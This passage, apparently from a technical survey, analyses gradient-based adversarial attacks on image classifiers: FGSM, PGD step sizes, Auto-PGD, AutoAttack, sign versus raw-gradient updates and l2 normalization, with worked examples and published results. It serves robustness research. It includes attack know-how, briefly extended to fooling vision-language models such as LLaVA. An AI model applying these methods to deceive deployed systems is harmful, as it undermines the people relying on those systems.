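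Random noise of the same size has a much weaker effect because its contributions mostly cancel. If each value moves up or down by ε at random, the expected change in a linear score is zero and the typical change is ε‖g‖₂. When all entries of the gradient have the same magnitude, the sign step changes the score by √n times that typical amount, or about 55 times on CIFAR-10. Training on noise therefore did little to protect the maxout network, which still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images after training with random shifts of ±ε, compared with 17.9% for a network trained on FGSM images.

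Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score also grows with n. If the weights and pixels keep their typical values as the image gets larger, w·x and the effect of the perturbation both grow in proportion to n, so their ratio stays constant. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which is 51 times as many pixels, and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers misclassified 2.7% of clean digits. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took perturbations of Euclidean length 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one, which is a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

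They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The images are 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise on the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns weights near 0 on the left and near 1 on the right, so its score is roughly the sum of the 5,000 pixels on the right. The boundary lies at 2,500, every image has a margin of 2,500, and ‖w‖₁ is 5,000. By the condition above, an attack succeeds only when ε exceeds 0.5. This pushes the right half past mid-grey, where a person would no longer be sure of the class either. Enlarging the image increases the margin and ‖w‖₁ in proportion, so the threshold stays at 0.5.

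A larger n therefore strengthens the attack only if ‖w‖₁ grows faster than the margin, which depends on the weights. In the enlarged digits, the weight pattern stretched along with the images, so the ratio of ‖w‖₁ to the margin could hardly change. In a freshly initialised network, engineers scale the weights by about 1/√n so that a unit's output has the same typical size however many inputs it has, but the sum of the absolute weights still grows as √n. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) uses this to correct the original argument, concluding that the effect of a sign step relative to the output grows as √n, not n. Going from CIFAR-10 to the larger photograph would multiply this effect by 7 instead of 49.

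They prove that this growth occurs at initialisation for most standard architectures. In their experiments it persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training, but weakened and eventually vanished as regularisation increased. Tanay and Griffin likewise found that heavy regularisation made their linear classifiers much harder to fool. The linearity argument seems to hold only for networks with many small weights that training does not force to line up with the image content.

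*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) raises a separate objection to the linear explanation. It reports that the path from an image to its FGSM example crosses more of a ReLU network's linear regions than a random path does, and concludes that the explanation rests on a false assumption. But a path can cross many regions while the network stays nearly linear along it, if the gradient changes only a little at each crossing. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves that this happens in wide two-layer networks with random weights. In these networks, the gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than the input's length, and one Euclidean gradient step within that range flips the sign of the output. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*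 (2022) extends the proof to networks with more layers. Neither result covers trained networks, on which a single step is much weaker than the best attack.

### The length of a sign step in other norms

A full sign step changes n values by ε each, so its l_p norm is εn^(1/p). The step is much longer in the l2 and l1 norms than in the max norm:

| Images | Values (n) | ε | l2 length | l1 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
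| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 235 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 96 |
| 224 by 224, colour | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.1 | 2,361 |

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest using this formula to set comparable budgets across norms. With these budgets, the steepest step has the same first-order gain in all three norms if the gradient is spread evenly over the image. The usual l2 and l1 budgets for CIFAR-10 are far smaller than the lengths in the table, so a model's higher robust accuracy under l2 attack is not evidence that l2 attacks are inherently weaker.

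### Repeating the step

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, ran FGSM on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. A budget of two brightness levels was enough to halve the accuracy of the Inception v3 network, but raising the budget to 32 levels made almost no further difference. If the loss had kept rising along the sign direction, as the straight-line approximation predicts, a budget sixteen times larger should have lowered accuracy much further.

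Their remedy was the basic iterative method, which takes many small sign steps and recomputes the gradient after each. They measured brightness from 0 to 255 and moved every value by one level per step. After each step they clipped a value that began at X and had reached X′ to

min{255, X + ε, max{0, X − ε, X′}}.

This enforces both the budget and the pixel range. With ε = 8, for example, a value that starts at 3 must stay between 0 and 11. The iterative method beat FGSM for budgets below 48 levels, with much finer perturbations. It stopped improving beyond that.

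Mądry and colleagues added a random starting point inside the cube, which gives the usual max-norm form of PGD. They used sign steps to make the step size easier to choose. The next section covers whether an attack needs the sign. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 56.1% accuracy against FGSM, 50.0% against seven PGD steps and 45.8% against twenty, so testing only with FGSM would have overstated its robustness by about ten points.

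Repeated steps can reach perturbations that are not just refinements of the corner FGSM finds. Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations that had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, so to first order they should have lowered the loss.

### Step size against budget

In sign-based PGD, a value with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly α at each step before clipping, so it moves at most αT from its starting point in T steps. An attack that starts from the unmodified image needs αT ≥ ε to reach the boundary. If the attack starts from a random point, a value may begin at −ε and have to reach +ε, which requires αT ≥ 2ε.

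In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) ran 40 steps with α = ε/40 from the centre and α = 2ε/40 from a random start, so that every pixel could reach every allowed value.

In the first setting, the 40 steps add up to exactly the budget, so a value reaches the boundary only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step. One step in the opposite direction cancels another, so the value finishes at 38/40 of the budget. Ten such steps leave it at half the budget. If the signs were random, the value would typically end about √40, or 6.3, steps from where it began, which is 16% of the budget. The boundary ratio under this setting therefore depends on the schedule as well as on the loss, and a low ratio may only mean that the pixels had too few steps to reach the boundary.

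The second setting allows more steps in the wrong direction. A value that starts at the centre and should end at +ε can spend its first ten steps moving to −0.5ε and still reach +ε in the remaining thirty.

| Source | ε | α | Steps | Total travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues | 8/255 | 1/255 | 10 | 1.25ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.33ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 training | 8/255 | 2/255 | 7 | 1.75ε |
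| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 test | 8/255 | 2/255 | 20 | 5ε |

Kurakin and colleagues started from the original image and picked the number of steps so that the attack could just reach the edge of the ball. The two middle rows fall short of 2ε even though those attacks start at random. In the CIFAR-10 training attack, a value that starts below −6/255 cannot reach +8/255 in seven steps, and an eighth of starting values are that low. The shortfall matters less on MNIST, where nearly every pixel is close to 0 or 1. Such a pixel can move in only one direction without leaving the pixel range, so it never has to travel much more than ε.

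*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports that some standard step sizes kept PGD from ever reaching the boundary, so the effective budget was significantly below the stated ε. This error makes a model appear more robust than it is.

Large steps, however, limit how precisely the attack can adjust each value. If an attack starts from the centre with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, each value can only take the nine offsets −8, −6 and so on up to 8 levels, unless the pixel range interferes. If the best offset is 3 levels, the attack will alternate between 2 and 4. A fixed α has to be large enough to cross the cube and small enough to settle inside it, and the right compromise varies from model to model.

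### An exercise on MNIST

In the tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, adversarial training cut a small network's MNIST error under PGD from 71% to 2.8%. The attack used ε = 0.1, α = 0.01 and 20 steps from the centre, for a total travel of 2ε. The chapter gives the complete code and then varies the attack on the adversarially trained network:

| Attack on the adversarially trained network | Error |
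|---|---|
| FGSM | 2.58% |
| PGD, 20 steps of 0.01 | 2.83% |
| PGD, 40 steps of 0.01 | 2.86% |
| PGD, 40 steps of 0.05 | 2.84% |
| PGD, 40 steps of 0.01, random start | 2.84% |

Doubling the number of steps fooled the network on three more of the 10,000 digits in the MNIST test set. According to the chapter, the gain was small because most perturbations had already hit the boundary of the cube, where further steps in the same direction change nothing. In the code, the run labeled "small_alpha" uses steps of 0.05, five times the default, so the exercise never tests steps smaller than the default. The attack clips the perturbation but not the image, so black pixels can fall to −0.1.

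Agreement among these runs is weak evidence of robustness, because all five attacks follow the same kind of gradient and the network trained on one of them. At three times the budget, extra effort did matter. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, with ε = 0.3, misclassified 4.4% of digits under FGSM and 6.8% under 40 PGD steps. With 100 steps and 20 random restarts, its error rose to 10.7%. (Training on FGSM alone can also collapse at large budgets, a problem that belongs with one-step training.)

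### Auto-PGD: adjusting the step during the attack

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) removed the need to choose the step size α. They found that with a fixed step size, the loss levels off after a few iterations and running the attack longer hardly helps. Their Auto-PGD starts with a very large step and halves it whenever progress stalls, so the user sets only the number of iterations.

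The first step size is 2ε, the full width of the cube. From any point inside the cube, a sign step of this size overshoots the boundary in every coordinate with a nonzero gradient, and clipping brings the point back to a corner. If the attack starts from the original image, its first step after clipping is therefore the same as FGSM.

After the first step, Auto-PGD adds momentum. It computes the ordinary clipped step, then moves three quarters of the way there and adds a quarter of the previous move. If a pixel went from 0 to ε on the first step and its gradient then changes sign, plain PGD with the same step size would move it by −2ε, to −ε. Auto-PGD moves it by −1.5ε + 0.25ε, to −0.25ε.

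At set checkpoints, the algorithm halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The algorithm kept the step size at the last checkpoint, and the best loss so far has not improved since.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the best point found so far. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. They get closer together so that the attack explores the whole cube first and refines its best point later. Halving at all eight checkpoints would reduce the step size from 2ε to ε/128, which is a sixteenth of a brightness level when ε is 8/255.

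The one-dimensional loss δ − 2δ² from the previous section shows why this helps. With fixed steps of 0.1, the attack ended up alternating between 0.2 and 0.3, on either side of the maximum at 0.25. The loss is the same at both points, so the first condition halves the step to 0.05, and the next step from either point lands on the maximum.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models trained for max-norm robustness. With cross-entropy as the loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The improvement was modest, with average robust accuracy at 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the fixed-step version that was most often the best of the six. Auto-PGD lost mainly on models whose defence masks the gradient, where the extreme fixed step of 2ε worked best.

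Changing the loss made a larger difference. When a network is very confident, the cross-entropy gradient can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Taking the sign scales up a tiny gradient entry but leaves a zero entry at zero. In one defended CIFAR-10 network, almost every gradient entry was rounded to zero. Dividing the class scores by a constant, which leaves every prediction unchanged, made PGD far more effective.

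Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss. It is the negative of the gap between the correct class's score and the highest wrong score, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all scores by a positive constant leaves the loss unchanged. With this loss, average robust accuracy under Auto-PGD fell to 48.53%, more than five points below the cross-entropy result, whereas the adaptive step size had lowered accuracy by less than one point.

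### AutoAttack and current practice

The same paper combines four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack. Two are versions of Auto-PGD. One increases the cross-entropy loss, and the other increases a targeted form of the DLR loss for each of nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

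Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that did not use randomised defences. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. For the exception, the original figure was 0.03 points lower and came from an attack with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each.

The corrections were small for ordinary adversarial training. For a CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues, AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy from 47.04% to 44.04%. Defences that disrupt gradients fared much worse. One CIFAR-10 model had 89.48% accuracy against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but 0% against the targeted DLR version. On MNIST, the random search usually did better than either version of Auto-PGD, so even a well-tuned sign attack can miss perturbations that an attack without gradients finds.

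AutoAttack is still the usual reference in 2026. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of the RobustBench leaderboard. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it at several max-norm budgets and says it is popular because of its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and mix of attacks.

The simpler attacks are also still in use. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, runs FGSM, PGD and Auto-PGD for the max norm. Its default PGD takes 100 steps of 2/255 with ε = 8/255, so the steps can total 25 times the budget. The ten RobustBench models in its evaluation range from 43.21% to 70.69% robust accuracy. The lowest figure is the one that Croce and Hein measured for the same model in 2020.

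Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. Researchers are still looking for something better. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), for example, compares AutoAttack with ensembles made up only of minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest successful perturbation instead of fixing ε in advance.

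## Does the attack need the sign? An experiment on raw gradients

For a single step across the whole max-norm budget, the sign of the gradient gives the largest first-order gain. This argument is weaker for an attack with many steps, because the budget limits the total perturbation and not the individual steps. One pixel can move a long way and another hardly at all, as long as neither ends more than ε from its original value. In practice, sign steps have usually worked better than raw gradient steps, even though the raw gradient also shows how much each pixel matters. Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) write in *WITCHcraft* that this "has puzzled the robustness community".

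*Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether the sign is necessary by comparing the sign-based attack with two attacks that use the raw gradient.

### Three updates

In the formulas below, clip limits every entry to between −ε and ε.

- **Sign PGD:** δ ← clip(δ + α sign(g))
- **Raw PGD:** δ ← clip(δ + αg)
- **Raw gradient descent (RGD):** h ← h + αg, with δ = clip(h)

RGD keeps a hidden perturbation h that it never clips, so h can grow beyond the budget. It uses a clipped copy of h to compute the next gradient and to produce the final image. If h starts at zero, it equals α times the sum of the gradients so far.

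Suppose a pixel may change by at most 8 brightness levels, and αg for this pixel is 10, 10 and then −5 levels. Raw PGD moves the pixel to 8, keeps it there, and then lowers it to 3. In RGD, h goes from 10 to 20 to 15, so the pixel stays at 8. Clipping discards 12 levels of upward movement in raw PGD, so a single weak reversal pulls the pixel off the limit. RGD keeps that movement in h, which makes it slower to respond if the reversal lasts. With further gradients of −5, raw PGD takes the pixel below zero on the next step, while RGD needs three more steps to bring it back to zero.

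Raw gradients are so small that they need very large step sizes. In their released code, Yang and colleagues suggest a step size such as 100 for RGD. In their experiments, they searched step sizes from 0.2ε to 2ε for sign PGD, and from 1 to more than 30,000 for the raw attacks.

### The seven-step test

In the main test, Yang and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, tuning the step size separately for each attack. They started sign PGD at a random point and the two raw attacks at the original image, because each attack did best from that starting point.

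| Steps | Robust accuracy, sign PGD | Raw PGD | RGD | Boundary ratio, sign PGD | Raw PGD | RGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.51% | 58.74% | 55.65% | 31.7% | 24.2% | 34.5% |
| 2 | 52.80% | 50.36% | 47.58% | 52.5% | 39.6% | 52.5% |
| 3 | 46.74% | 46.70% | 45.14% | 74.5% | 47.8% | 60.1% |
| 4 | 44.89% | 45.58% | 43.97% | 78.1% | 52.2% | 64.3% |
| 5 | 43.84% | 44.98% | 43.40% | 83.2% | 55.3% | 67.0% |
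| 6 | 43.43% | 44.68% | 43.04% | 85.0% | 57.4% | 69.0% |
| 7 | 43.19% | 44.54% | 42.88% | 86.9% | 59.1% | 70.6% |

After seven steps, sign PGD was 1.35 points stronger than raw PGD, and RGD was another 0.31 points stronger. Starting from the original image instead of a random point changed the final accuracy by at most 0.16 points, and RGD was the strongest attack in both cases.

Raw PGD was clearly ahead of sign PGD after one and two steps, but we can infer little about the sign itself from this, because the first row of the table shows an attack tuned for seven steps and stopped after one. From a uniformly random start, a sign step of size α moves a fraction α/(2ε) of the pixels to the limit, if we ignore the pixel range. The boundary ratio of 31.7% after one step therefore implies that α was about 0.63ε, or five brightness levels, whereas FGSM would have moved every pixel by eight levels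 from the original image.

Raw PGD and RGD perform the same calculation on the first step, since both start from zero and have no earlier steps to build on. The 3-point gap between them in the first row can only come from RGD's larger step size. RGD can probably use a larger step because its hidden total keeps a pixel with a strong gradient from jumping back the first time the gradient reverses. In raw PGD, a step large enough to move the pixels with weak gradients may send those with strong gradients back and forth across the cube.

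### A large enough raw step is a sign step

Projecting a very large raw gradient step onto the ball gives the steepest step. With a max-norm budget of ε, the step is large enough when α is at least ε divided by the smallest nonzero |gᵢ|. Clipping a raw step of that size from zero perturbation gives exactly the FGSM step.

For example, let g = (0.002, −0.0005, 0.0001) and ε = 0.0314, which is 8/255:

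| Step size α | Clipped perturbation |
|---|---|
| 10 | (0.02, −0.005, 0.001) |
| 100 | (0.0314, −0.0314, 0.01) |
| 400 | (0.0314, −0.0314, 0.0314) |

With α = 10, the perturbation is still proportional to the gradient. With α = 400, only the signs are left.

Roth and colleagues point out that on later steps, an infinitely large step size inside the projection puts all the weight on the current gradient and none on the previous point. Raw PGD then jumps at each step to the corner of the cube given by the signs of the latest gradient, as sign PGD does with a step of 2ε. RGD jumps to the corner given by the signs of the summed gradients, so it still has the effect of the sign function even though its formula omits it. After seven steps, 70.6% of its pixels were at the limit, where the size of the hidden value doesn't affect the image.

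The comparison also mixes two effects of the sign. The sign makes every pixel in an image move by the same amount, and it makes the steps equally long for every image. Raw PGD uses one α for all images, although their gradients can differ in length by a factor of a thousand. Yang and colleagues found that many pixels stayed at zero under raw PGD, and some may belong to images whose whole gradient was small. Rescaling each image's gradient to a common length would separate the two effects, but neither raw update does this.

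### Does filling the budget explain the result?

Yang and colleagues argue that sign PGD beats raw PGD because it changes the pixels more and brings more of them to the limit. They support this with a theorem about a network with one hidden ReLU layer and a squared-error loss L. If a step changes the perturbation by Δ, the theorem states that

L_new − L_old ≤ (√2/2) |w₁|ᵀ|w₂||Δ| (√L_new + √L_old),

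where w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two layers and the bars take the absolute value of every entry.

The left side equals (√L_new − √L_old)(√L_new + √L_old), so the last factor cancels. For this loss, √L is the absolute prediction error divided by √2, so one step can increase the prediction error by at most |w₁|ᵀ|w₂||Δ|. The theorem shows that a tiny change cannot produce a huge gain, but it does not show that larger changes produce larger gains. A large step can gain much less than the bound, and a step against the gradient can lower the loss even though it has the same bound.

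The measurements do not support the explanation well either. From the fourth step on, raw PGD changed the pixels more per step than sign PGD. On the seventh step, the average change was 0.0048 for raw PGD and 0.0032 for sign PGD. Yet over steps four to seven, robust accuracy fell by only 2.16 points under raw PGD, compared with 3.55 points under sign PGD.

RGD is a clearer counterexample, since it was the strongest attack even though its share of pixels at the limit was 16 percentage points lower than sign PGD's. After two steps, both attacks had a boundary ratio of 52.5%, but robust accuracy was 47.58% under RGD and 52.80% under sign PGD. An attack's strength must therefore depend on which pixels reach the limit and on which side, as well as on how many do.

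Using too little of the budget can still weaken an attack. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of classifiers for cybersecurity data, found that ten sign steps of 0.01 were weaker than a single FGSM step. Those ten steps can move a value by at most 0.1, a third of 0.30, the largest budget the study discusses. The attack grew stronger with every increase in step size and overtook FGSM at steps of 0.05 and above. An attack's steps must add up to enough distance to reach the limit, but once they do, the boundary ratio is a poor measure of the attack's strength.

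### How much RGD gains

Yang and colleagues repeated the seven-step comparison in 19 combinations of model, dataset and budget. RGD gave lower robust accuracy than sign PGD in 17 of them and tied in two. The median reduction was about a third of a point, and only one reduction exceeded one point. The smallest nonzero difference, 0.03 points, was less than the variation between repeated runs of sign PGD.

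Raw PGD beat sign PGD in four of the 19 cases, none of them on CIFAR-10. Its worst result came at the larger budget of 16/255, where it left a ResNet-18 with 19.11% accuracy, compared with 14.19% under sign PGD and 13.37% under RGD. At 4/255, the three attacks performed about equally on the ResNet-18 from the main test. With a budget this small, RGD ends up clipping most pixels anyway.

Seven steps is also a short attack. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that PGD may need thousands of iterations to estimate robustness accurately. RGD's lead over sign PGD shrank as Yang and colleagues increased the number of steps from 5 to 10 to 20, and they recommend RGD mainly for attacks with few steps. They also replaced the first two of Auto-PGD's 100 steps with RGD steps, which lowered the final robust accuracy by at most 0.33 points on ten of eleven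 models and made no difference on the other.

The gains were larger in transfer attacks, where the attacker computes a perturbation on one model and uses it against another. Yang and colleagues attacked an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 with ten steps at 8/255. Sign PGD did slightly better on that network, fooling it on 99.97% of images, compared with 99.30% for RGD. RGD's perturbations transferred better to a DenseNet-121, fooling it on 59.42% of images, compared with 54.52% for sign PGD and 24.34% for raw PGD.

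Adversarial training produced the largest differences. With five attack steps per training image, a small ResNet had 29.32% robust accuracy after training on sign PGD and 44.67% after training on RGD. Its accuracy on clean images was lower with RGD, at 76.35% compared with 84.41%. With ten attack steps, the gap in robust accuracy narrowed from 15 points to 9. Yang and colleagues measured robustness in this experiment only with a ten-step PGD attack, so a stronger attack could change the robust accuracy figures.

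### Direction, fluctuation and curvature

Another criticism of the sign is that it distorts the gradient's direction. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2021) replaces each sign step with a raw gradient step of the same Euclidean length. For n pixels, gradient g and a sign step of size α per pixel, the first-order gain is α‖g‖₁ for the sign step and α√n‖g‖₂ for the raw gradient step, which is never smaller.

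This comparison holds the Euclidean length fixed, but the attack has a max-norm budget. For g = (3, −4), the sign step is α(1, −1) and gains 7α. The replacement is α(0.85, −1.13) and gains 7.07α, but it moves the second value 13% further. If α equals the whole budget ε, clipping reduces the replacement to ε(0.85, −1), which gains only 6.55ε, less than the sign step's 7ε. Cheng and colleagues' method can therefore help while its steps stay within the budget, and they acknowledge that clipping distorts its later steps. They report improvements of up to 27.5% in transfer attacks, but a better transfer rate does not show that the method finds a higher loss on the original model.

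Chiang and colleagues suggest that the sign's strong fluctuations may help an attack escape from poor solutions where the gradient is small. They added more fluctuation by multiplying each pixel's sign step by a random factor between 0 and 2. Against the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, this lowered robust accuracy from 47.04% to 45.92% with 20 steps, but only from 45.29% to 45.20% with 100. Randomness can therefore help a short sign attack, but both versions used the sign, so the experiment cannot show that fluctuation is why the sign beats the raw gradient.

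A third possible explanation is curvature. Balles and colleagues found that sign descent should do better than ordinary gradient descent when the loss curves mainly along the coordinate axes and its largest curvature is much greater than the average. Both conditions are common in training, where the coordinates are the network's weights. In an attack, the coordinates are pixels, and neighbouring pixels feed into the same filters. Their effects on the loss are therefore unlikely to be independent, so the loss may not curve mainly along the coordinate axes.

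### Scaling each pixel by its past gradients

The sign function also has a close connection to adaptive optimisers, which give each coordinate its own step size. Dividing a gradient entry by its own absolute value leaves only its sign:

sign(gᵢ) = gᵢ / √(gᵢ²).

Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, replace gᵢ² with a record of past gradients. In matrix form, they divide g by the square root of a diagonal matrix that has one entry per pixel. The result is AdaGrad, an established training optimiser, which *Adapting Step-size* (2023) had already applied to attacks. On step t, pixel i moves by

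α gᵢ(t) / √(gᵢ(1)² + … + gᵢ(t)²),

and the attack then projects the image back onto the allowed set.

If a pixel's gradient is 4, 4 and then −1 over three steps, sign steps move the pixel by α, α and −α. AdaGrad moves it by α, 0.71α and −0.17α, so the weak reversal has little effect. But AdaGrad still moves two pixels with constant gradients of 4 and 0.004 by equal amounts. Its steps reflect how each pixel's gradient changes over time, while RGD's steps also reflect differences in gradient size between pixels, until clipping removes them.

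Tao and colleagues computed attacks on an undefended ResNet-34 for 1,000 ImageNet images, using ten steps with ε = 8/255 and α = ε/10. The table gives the share of images that fooled this network and three others.

| Attack | ResNet-34 | DenseNet-121 | Inception v3 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign PGD | 98.7% | 20.6% | 20.5% | 12.2% |
| Basic iterative method | 99.6% | 24.9% | 20.6% | 13.5% |
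| AdaGrad | 99.8% | 28.4% | 21.4% | 14.4% |
| Sign of momentum | 100% | 47.2% | 36.8% | 26.0% |
| AdaMI | 100% | 51.5% | 38.4% | 28.0% |

The basic iterative method is a fairer baseline than PGD, because PGD starts at a random point and ten steps of ε/10 are too few to cross the cube. AdaGrad's first step is at most α and its later steps are shorter, so with these settings no pixel can reach the max-norm limit in ten steps. AdaGrad still fooled ResNet-34 on 99.8% of images, so an attack on an undefended network does not need to reach that limit.

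The paper's new method, AdaMI, applies the same idea to momentum, a decaying sum of past gradients. It divides the momentum by the square root of a moving average of the squared momentum. If the average covers only the current step, AdaMI reduces to the ordinary attack that uses the sign of the momentum.

The clearest gains came from white-box attacks on models that answer questions about images. LLaVA-1.5 answered 47.3% of questions correctly on clean images, 22.1% under PGD, 20.9% under the sign of momentum and 18.5% under AdaMI. The corresponding figures for PrismVLM were 56.9%, 26.1%, 26.0% and 21.5%. Tao and colleagues concede that some of their improvements in transfer are marginal. One reason to expect this is that when Balles and colleagues randomly shuffled the factors by which the Adam optimiser scales its sign steps, ordinary training went about as well as before.

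*The Power of Decaying Steps* (Tao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) attributes the sign's problems to its step size. A sign step is a gradient step with step size α/|gᵢ| for pixel i, so the step size grows as the gradient shrinks near a maximum, and the pixel overshoots. Their remedy never lets a pixel's step size increase. As evidence of instability, they show that sign attacks computed on a ResNet-50 fooled an Inception v3 network on 37.1% of images after two steps but only 15.5% after twenty. Overshooting could explain the drop, but the extra steps could also have fitted the perturbation too closely to the ResNet-50, in which case the attack on the ResNet-50 itself may have kept improving.

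Both papers prove that their momentum methods converge, but the proofs assume that the loss is concave (curves downwards) over the allowed set. They justify this assumption by noting that the set is small and that adversarial examples have a higher loss than the original image. Neither fact implies concavity, because a loss can rise without curving downwards. Within a single linear region of a ReLU network, cross-entropy is convex in the input, so the loss there curves upwards or not at all.

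## The Euclidean norm: dividing the gradient by its length

With a Euclidean budget ε, the steepest step is εg/‖g‖₂, which keeps the gradient's direction and sets its length to ε. The division matters because the length of a cross-entropy gradient depends heavily on how confident the network is.

### What the division achieves

Let zᵢ be the network's score for class i, pᵢ the probability it computes from the scores, and y the correct class. Croce and Hein give the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss as

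g = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ,

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. Their probabilities add up to 1 − p_y, so every term shrinks as p_y approaches 1. With two classes, g is exactly 1 − p_y times the gradient of the gap between the two scores, and dividing by ‖g‖₂ cancels that factor.

Suppose the gradient has length 0.0001 and the budget is 0.5. A raw step with step size 1 moves the image by 0.0001, or 1/5,000 of the budget. The normalized step multiplies the gradient by 5,000 and moves the image the full 0.5. Its first-order gain is only 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.00005, so the step seems pointless.

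The actual gain can be far larger. Suppose there are two classes, the correct one leads by 12.6 in score, and its lead falls by 30 per unit of distance along the gradient. The gradient of the loss then has length 0.0001. If the lead keeps falling at that rate, the normalized step reduces it by 15, to −2.4. The probability of the correct class drops to 8%. The loss rises from 0.000003 to about 2.5, which is about 50,000 times the predicted gain. Although the loss was not linear, the gradient gave the right direction because the scores were.

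The gradient's length also changes during the attack. It reaches 15 where the two classes tie, 150,000 times its starting value. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2019) normalizes the gradient for this reason.

AI Village got a much higher attack success rate on CIFAR-10 after dividing the gradient by its Euclidean length. A sign step with the same ε had an even higher success rate, but its Euclidean length was 55 times that of the normalized step.

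### When the gradient is zero or mostly noise

If g is zero, the normalized step is 0/0. Programmers usually guard against this by adding a small constant to the denominator. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025), a study of neural networks as models of the brain, includes such a constant in its l2 attack. But if the gradient is much shorter than the constant, the step is again too small. With a constant of 10⁻⁸ and a gradient of length 10⁻¹², the step has only about a ten-thousandth of its intended length.

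Rounding can also distort the gradient's direction before the gradient reaches zero. In single precision, the usual number format for neural networks, p_y rounds to exactly 1 once the correct class's score leads by about 17, so the ∇z_y term disappears. The wrong classes' tiny probabilities stay nonzero until the lead is about 100. Between these two leads, the computed gradient leaves out the correct class's score, and normalizing gives this distorted direction full length. Yu (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, identifies rounding and underflow (numbers too small to store) as key sources of error in cross-entropy attacks.

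In the worst case, the computed gradient is only noise and its direction is random. A random vector in 3,072 dimensions typically has a component of about 1/55 of its length along any given direction. A step of 0.5 would therefore move the image about 0.009 along the true gradient, forwards or backwards with equal probability.

A failed attack on a very confident network is therefore weak evidence of robustness. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) found that many of the CIFAR-10 images on which attacks such as FGSM failed had a loss below 10⁻⁸. One remedy is to compute the loss with the second most likely class as the target, and another is to rescale the scores, which Croce and Hein tested. Yu derives a scaling factor that minimizes the rounding error, and the resulting loss gave stronger attacks than cross-entropy or DLR on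 MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Attackers can also check the gradient by running an attack that doesn't use it. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), gradient-free attacks should almost always do worse than gradient-based ones, so if they do better, the model is probably masking its gradients.

### Rescaling onto the ball

The l2 form of PGD adds αg/‖g‖₂ to the perturbation δ at each step and, if δ is then longer than ε, multiplies it by ε/‖δ‖₂. For example, if ε = 0.5 and δ = (0.3, 0.4), δ is already on the boundary. A step of (0.2, 0) leads to (0.5, 0.4), which has length 0.64, and rescaling gives (0.39, 0.31). The second value falls from 0.4 to 0.31, even though the gradient's second component is zero. Max-norm clipping with a limit of 0.4 would instead turn (0.5, 0.4) into (0.4, 0.4), reducing only the first value.

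Clipping thus changes the perturbation's direction but touches only the values that are over the limit. Rescaling preserves the direction and shrinks every value. Under an l2 budget the pixels compete, and an early change fades unless later gradients keep renewing it. On the boundary, the attack comes to rest when g points the same way as δ, since rescaling then undoes each step exactly. (The section on one-step training turns this condition into an equation for the best perturbation.)

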